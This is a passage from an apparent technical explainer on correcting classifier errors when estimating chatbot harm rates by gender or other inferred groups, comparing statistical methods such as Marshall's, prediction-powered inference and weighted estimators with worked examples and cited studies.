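Sampling unflagged users in proportion to a risk score, as Pinterest does with items, finds more of the harm that the labeller misses for the same effort, as long as the score has some relation to that harm. Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly to favour high scores in a simulation with 10,000 sampled items. Sampling in proportion to the score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. The interval widened because a few items with low scores carried very large weights.

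## What can be used when the assumptions fail?

A company that has asked several hundred harmed users for their gender can measure its classifier's error rates among harmed users, so it doesn't have to assume that the classifier errs equally often on harmed and unharmed people. Several methods do this, and they differ in precision and in how quickly their estimates go out of date. A company without such a sample has to make a different assumption, report a range instead of a single estimate, or change the question it is trying to answer.

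### Error rates for harmed users only

In the failed gender example, the classifier labels 50% of women and 8% of men as women overall, but 55% and 12% of those who came to harm. It labels 512 of the 1,400 harmed users as women, and the correction with the overall rates turns a true ratio of 2 into 3.2. With the harmed users' own rates, the same formula gives

harmed women = (512 − 0.12 × 1,400) / (0.55 − 0.12) = 344 / 0.43 = 800

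which is the true number. A second matrix, for unharmed users, gives the 39,200 unharmed women, so women's harm rate comes out at 2%. Using two matrices removes the need for the first of the five conditions and leaves the others in place.

Marshall's inverse matrix method reaches the same answer from the predictive values among harmed users. Of the 512 labelled as women, 440 are women (85.9%), and so are 360 of the 888 labelled as men (40.5%), which gives

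harmed women = 0.859 × 512 + 0.405 × 888 = 800

The method failed earlier because it used the predictive values for all users. It also works when harm labels are wrong, if the validation covers harm as well as gender. The analyst then finds the share of truly harmed women in each of the four combinations of gender and harm labels, including the two "not flagged" ones.

Marshall's method is more precise, but its predictive values go out of date sooner. Suppose women's harm rate later falls to 1%, the same as men's, while the classifier still labels 55% of harmed women and 12% of harmed men as women. It then labels 292 of 1,000 harmed users as women. The separate matrix gives the correct number of harmed women, (292 − 120) / 0.43 = 400. The old predictive values give 538, and a ratio of women's harm rate to men's of 1.7, so the company wouldn't notice that the disparity had gone. Marshall's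 method therefore needs a new validation sample for each period, whereas a separate matrix can be reused until the error rates change.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the machine labels and subtracts their average error:

estimate = average machine label in the log − average (machine label − true label) in the validation sample

In the example, the machine count of harmed women is 512. The classifier misses 360 harmed women and mistakes 72 harmed men for women, so the corrected count is 512 + 360 − 72 = 800. If the company validates a random tenth of the harmed users, it will find about 36 missed women and seven men mistaken for women, each representing ten users.

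This method requires no model of the errors, which can depend on harm, on topic or on the errors in another label. However, the validated users must be a random sample of the users in the estimate. The method failed in the simulation by Lee and colleagues because this condition was not met.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues published in 2023, relaxes the sampling requirement. The validated users need not all have had the same chance of selection, as long as the analyst knows each user's chance and it is never zero. Every user starts with the machine's prediction, and each validated user also gets a correction:

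corrected label = prediction + (true label − prediction) / chance of selection

Averaging these over all users gives the estimate. The formula suits a company that deliberately validates more of the users its harm labeller flags. Its margins of error can be too narrow if a few rarely selected users have most of the statistical weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared prediction-powered inference with the Rogan-Gladen correction. They proved that, with a large random validation sample, the correction always has the higher variance unless the labels are perfect. They also tested both on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using a random tenth of the votes for validation and language models as judges. The 90% intervals for the share of votes that one chatbot won had these average widths:

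| Method | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 76 to 96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |

An interval 96 points wide rules out almost nothing. PPI++ is a refinement that decides how far to trust the machine:

estimate = average true label in the validation sample + λ × (average machine label in the log − average machine label in the validation sample)

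The estimator is ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ is one, and it does not use the machine's predictions when λ is zero. PPI++ uses the value of λ that gives the lowest variance.

The comparison omits the simpler method of using only the 41 to 49 validated votes. By the usual formula, that would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges' labels seem to have added nothing. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the gender classifier in the example is no better. Chen and colleagues give variance formulas that show how well the classifier would do if the company validated 700 randomly chosen harmed users from a very large log with the example's proportions and already knew what share of all its users are women.

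| Method | Standard error of women's share of harmed users | 95% range for the ratio of harm rates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate matrix for harmed users | 3.8 points | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0 points | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| The 700 validated users alone | 1.9 points | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| PPI++ or Marshall's method | 1.7 points | 1.8 to 2.3 |

Ordinary prediction-powered inference does slightly worse here than discarding the machine labels. PPI++ and Marshall's method, which are equivalent for yes-or-no labels in large samples, do slightly better than discarding them. The improvement is about the same as from validating another 170 users, so a company that can get 700 harmed users to state their gender hardly needs this classifier. A classifier that recognised 95% of each group would be much more useful. It would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points, which would otherwise require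 five times as many validated users.

### An audit that looks for the misses

Companies often validate a label by checking a sample of the cases given that label. In the example, this check would show that 86% of the harmed users labelled as women are women, but it would miss the 360 harmed women labelled as men.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how badly such misses can distort results, though it studies pay rather than harm. A small language model labelled which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. About 95% of its positive labels were right according to the posting's text, but it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. It tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long postings were for better-paid jobs, so the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than similar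 ones that the model caught.

These errors are differential because the chance of a miss depends on the outcome. The estimated pay premium for remote jobs over comparable jobs was about 9% with the model's labels and about 15% after correction. When Farahat used the employers' own records to remove the false positives from the labels, the estimate moved slightly further from the truth, whereas removing the misses eliminated the bias. Keeping the same number of misses but choosing them at random removed about two-thirds of the bias, so the bias depended more on which jobs the model missed than on how many.

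The audit design has four main steps:

1. Divide the records into ten cells by how likely the label is to be positive, given the known characteristics, and divide each cell into records with a positive and a negative label.
2. Check 150 to 300 records as a pilot, with some from every division.
3. Use the pilot to decide where to check more. The number of further checks in a division is proportional to its size multiplied by how much the errors vary within it.
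4. Correct each cell's totals by adding the errors found, each divided by the record's chance of selection.

The last step uses the formula from design-based supervised learning, which never divides by J, so a weak classifier can't magnify a small mistake in the error rates. In the gender example, 71% of the harmed users checked in the third step would be those labelled as men.

The people who check the labels must not see the outcome. The human reader's judgments of which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as steeply when salaries were visible as when they were hidden, though with 200 postings this is only suggestive. A company should hide users' gender from anyone who checks the harm labels, but hiding it completely may be impossible because a conversation about a pregnancy, for example, reveals it. Removing too much text can also remove evidence the checker needs. When Farahat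 deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, 6% to 12% of the postings lost their evidence of remote work.

The design is seriously limited for group labels because a reader can't tell from a conversation whether its author is a woman, as they can tell from a posting whether a job is remote. The company has to ask, and some users won't answer. Ruling out misses also takes many checks. Farahat checked 336 of the 28,500 postings that had neither a positive label nor a remote-work keyword and found no remote jobs, but the rate among such postings could still be as high as 0.9%. After 650 checks in all, the 95% interval for the corrected pay gap still included the uncorrected figure. The employers' own records, which the correction didn't use, show a gap of about 16%, which is better evidence that the correction moved the estimate in the right direction.

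### Modelling the errors

The methods so far treat the errors as something to measure and subtract. The likelihood method that TeBlunthuis recommends describes how they arise. It combines a model of the true groups, a model of harm in each group, and an error model, which gives the chance of each label for each true group and harm status. For a user whose gender nobody has checked, it adds up the possibilities:

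P(harm, label) = Σ P(group) × P(harm | group) × P(label | group, harm)

In the failed example, the probability that a user is both harmed and labelled as a woman is 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.55 for women plus 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.12 for men, which is 0.00512, or 512 users in 100,000. Only one of these terms applies to a validated user, because the user's true group is known. Maximum likelihood then finds the group shares, harm rates and classifier error rates that best fit all the data.

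TeBlunthuis tested the method on simulated data in which the classifier was 74% accurate and its errors depended on the outcome. Treating the classifier's labels as true gave an effect with the wrong sign. Only two of the four corrections tested gave estimates centred on the true effect. These were the likelihood method and multiple imputation, which was less precise. Multiple imputation fills in the missing true labels many times at random, using the outcome as one of the predictors, and averages the results. When few cases had true labels, a correction that assumed nondifferential error did nearly as badly as no correction.

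Even a highly accurate classifier can still bias estimates. On 448,000 comments from news sites, Google's Perspective classifier matched human annotators' toxicity labels 92% of the time, but it too often labeled comments toxic when the commenters mentioned their race or ethnicity. In a regression using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but the annotators' labels showed no such relationship.

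When the data contain only a group label and a harm label, the likelihood method has no real advantage over Marshall's, since both use the same information. It helps when the analyst knows something about why the classifier makes errors. In the failed example, the errors depend on topic, and within each topic the classifier errs equally often on harmed and unharmed users. By including topic in the error model, the analyst can therefore estimate the error rates from all validated users, most of whom were not harmed, and needs far fewer harmed ones.

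That saving depends on the error model being right. If harmed women also write differently from other women who discuss the same topic, the bias returns, and the fitted model may not show it. TeBlunthuis suggests testing whether adding the outcome to the error model improves its fit, but with 20 harmed women in the validation sample, this test would detect only large differences. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. The paper's first recommendation is to try the analysis on the human-labelled cases alone, whose estimates were less precise but unbiased in every simulation.

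### When no one has both labels

Often the company knows how well its classifier works in general, but doesn't know both the true gender and the harm status of any user. For example, it may have only a public list showing that 90% of people called Robin in some country are women. The analyst can turn such probabilities into labels or keep them as probabilities.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared these two options for lending, where US law often prevents companies from asking applicants their race. (This is a different Chen from the one who compared corrections for language-model judges.) The thresholded estimator assigns everyone whose probability exceeds a cut-off to a group and drops the rest. The weighted estimator counts each person partly in each group:

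harm rate for women = Σ P(woman) × harm / Σ P(woman)

where harm is one for a harmed user and zero for anyone else.

One of their examples has two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. In the rich one, 70 people belong to group A and 30 to group B, and the bank approves everyone. In the poor one, 30 belong to group A and 70 to group B, and the bank approves no one. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. The thresholded estimator assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B, so it reports a gap of 100 points, while the weighted estimator gives exactly 40.

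It succeeds because, within a neighbourhood, approval has nothing to do with group. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs something different:

| Method | What must be unrelated | Among whom |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Harm and the inferred group | People of the same true group |
| Weighted estimator | Harm and the true group | People with the same predictors |

The weighted estimator's assumption is odd for a study of disparities because it rules out the possibility that the chatbot treats women worse than men who write the same things. It does allow women to be harmed more often because they discuss riskier topics, if topic is one of the predictors. The assumption is most defensible when an algorithm makes the decision using only information included in the predictors.

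When the assumption fails, the error has a simple form. For large samples, Chen and colleagues show that

estimated rate − true rate = − average covariance of group and outcome among people with the same predictors / group's share of all people

If women come to harm more often than men with the same predictors, the covariance for women is positive, so the estimate for women is too low. The estimate for men is too high, and the gap looks smaller than it is. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, give the case of Black applicants who are less likely to get a loan than comparable White applicants, where the weighted estimator must understate the gap. (They print the formula without its minus sign, which would reverse the direction.)

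The direction of the bias is much harder to predict for thresholded labels. In about 17 million US mortgage applications, with race inferred from the neighbourhood, the thresholded estimator overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimator understated them. Chen and colleagues had derived four conditions that together guarantee an overstatement, but only one clearly held. The effects related to the other three worked in the opposite direction and happened to be weaker. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and tended to increase the overstatement. A strict rule like OpenAI's 95% cut-off for names therefore does not guarantee a more accurate comparison between groups.

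Turning probabilities into labels can also make a wrong estimate look precise. In the main simulation in Kurbucz (2026), *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, assigning everyone to their most probable group produced a confidence interval that was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true effect only 1% of the time. Kurbucz instead keeps the probabilities and measures how steeply the outcome rises with them. In the original gender example, where the errors were unrelated to harm, users labelled as women had a harm rate 0.54 percentage points higher than users labelled as men, and were 54 percentage points more likely to be women. Dividing 0.54 points by 0.54 gives the true difference of one point. The method assumes that the probability reveals nothing more about harm once the true group is known. This is close to the Rogan-Gladen assumption, so the method fails in the same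 circumstances.

### Bracketing the answer

Since the two assumptions differ, an analyst can apply both methods and compare the results. In the failed example, suppose the analyst knows each user's topic as well as the label, and the share of women in each combination.

| | Share who are women | Harmed users |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as women, personal topics | 77% | 420 |
| Labelled as women, technical topics | 91% | 92 |
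| Labelled as men, personal topics | 19% | 580 |
| Labelled as men, technical topics | 32% | 308 |

Multiplying across and adding gives a weighted estimate of about 616 harmed women instead of 800, and a ratio of 1.2. The Rogan-Gladen correction gave 3.2, so the true ratio of 2 lies between the two estimates. The weighted estimate is too low because women are harmed more often than men with the same topic and label. The correction is too high because harmed users of either gender are more likely to be labeled "woman" than unharmed users of the same gender. Whenever both of these conditions hold, and the probabilities and error rates are accurate, the two estimates bracket the true difference.

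The analyst has to justify both statements with evidence from outside the log. Evidence that stereotyped topics drive the classifier and that harm is concentrated in those topics might support the second. The first is close to the question the study is meant to answer, so the bracket can show how large a disparity might be but is weak evidence that there is one.

Without any assumptions, the data can only give bounds on each group's harm rate. Kurbucz summarises a 2022 result by Kallus and colleagues, which shows that if nobody observes the outcome and the true group together, the data can't reveal which group had the outcome among people with the same predictors. For rare harms, this makes the bounds too wide to be useful. Both inferred groups in the example contain thousands of women and thousands of men, so anywhere from none to all of the 1,400 harmed users could be women, and women's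 harm rate could be anything from 0% to 3.5%.

Sensitivity analysis is more useful. The analyst repeats the correction with a range of plausible error rates for harmed users and reports how the answer changes. These are the results for the 512 harmed users labelled as women in the failed example:

| Harmed women labelled as women | Harmed men labelled as women | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 3.2 |
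| 55% | 8% | 2.3 |
| 55% | 12% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 16% | 1.3 |
| 65% | 20% | 0.9 |

The first row uses the overall error rates. The disparity disappears if harmed women and harmed men are both about 12 points more likely to be labeled "woman" than women and men in general. Readers can judge whether a link that strong is believable. In the invented topic example, the difference was four or five points, and with a sharper contrast between topics it reached 16 points for women. So the table supports a claim that women are probably harmed more often, but not any particular ratio.

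Even a small sample with both labels improves on this. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues add the outcome itself to the predictors of race, alongside surname and neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, place, outcome) ∝ P(race | place, outcome) × P(surname | race)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Census data supply the last term. Estimating the other term requires some people whose race and outcome are both known, and where there are few of them, the method relies on census figures for the neighbourhood. When the outcome is one of the predictors, people with the same predictors also have the same outcome, so the weighted estimator's bias disappears if the probabilities are accurate. Marshall applied the same idea by using predictive values specific to each outcome. The formula assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, which could fail if a chatbot works less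 well in some languages.

### Changing the question

A company can also report harm rates by inferred group and say that the groups are inferred. In the failed example, these are the raw rates of 2.06% and 1.18%. The group labels need no correction because the classifier's output now defines the groups. The harm labels still need correction, and checking them separately in each inferred group is enough, since the company knows every user's inferred group.

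Harm rates for inferred groups are most useful if the chatbot acts on the same inferences. They don't measure the difference between actual women and men. If they are read that way, the half of women whom this classifier labels as men are counted in the wrong group. The groups also change whenever the company changes the classifier, so a trend across two versions may reflect only that change.

Another approach is to vary the user's name and compare the chatbot's answers. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using models that are now several generations old. They took the first message of real ChatGPT conversations, generated answers as if the user had a typically female or a typically male name, and had a language model judge whether the difference between the two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. Because the researchers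 chose the names, they needed no gender classifier and had no gender classification errors to correct.

Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers to random English prompts showed a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was highest for requests to write a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The answers did not differ significantly in quality. Human raters largely agreed with the model's judgments about gender but agreed less with those about race.

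The design isolates one cause, the chatbot's reaction to a name, and leaves out most others. Eloundou and colleagues note that it misses differences in how groups write and what they write about, and that they could not determine the effects on users' lives. The design also covers only the first answer, because a different answer would have led the user to write something else next. If women discussed riskier topics than men and the chatbot ignored names, this test would find no difference, even though women came to harm more often.

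### Asking the users

The most direct solution is to judge harm in conversations from people who have stated their gender and age, so that there is no group label to correct. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts donated by 47 users of Character.AI and 45 users of Replika, two AI companion services. They also included 110 people who had talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks in a controlled study. They examined how each chatbot responds when users are distressed or express strong beliefs.

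These numbers are too small for comparisons by gender. The team excluded non-binary users and those who hadn't disclosed their gender because there were so few, and treated all its comparisons between groups of users as exploratory. GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than with men's, but this difference did not pass the strictest statistical test. Only five differences between groups did, and all five concerned what people talked about.

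The shortage is worse for a rare harm. If 55 of the 110 GPT-4.1 users were women and 2% of women were harmed, the study would include about one harmed woman. Detecting a difference between 2% and 1% with the usual 80% probability requires about 2,300 women and 2,300 men. Donors may also differ from other users, and self-reported gender doesn't correct errors in the other label. Chu and colleagues used a language model to classify the chatbots' responses, and it found only about a third of those in which the chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere.

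A company can recruit 4,600 users far more easily than outside researchers can, and the law is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but generally allows it with a person's explicit consent. Gender and age are not special categories, so a company needs only an ordinary legal basis to ask about them. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

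### Which method fits which data

| Available data | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| True group and harm for a random sample that includes several hundred harmed users | Marshall's method or PPI++ | Needs a new sample for each period |
| The same, from an earlier period with similar error rates | Separate matrices for harmed and unharmed users | Wide margins if J is small |
| True group and harm for a sample with known but unequal chances of selection | Design-based supervised learning, with an audit that covers the misses | A few users may carry most of the weight |
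| True group and harm for fewer harmed users, plus the topics or other causes of error | Likelihood method | The error model must be right |
| True group for some users, but not their harm status | Rogan-Gladen correction and weighted estimator as a bracket, with sensitivity analysis | The direction of both biases must be known |
| Only group probabilities from public data, such as name lists | Weighted estimator, with sensitivity analysis | Hides any difference between women and men with the same predictors |
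| No true groups at all | Harm by inferred group, or swapped names | Does not compare actual women and men |
| Donated conversations with self-reported attributes | Direct comparison, after correcting the harm labels | Few users, who chose to take part |
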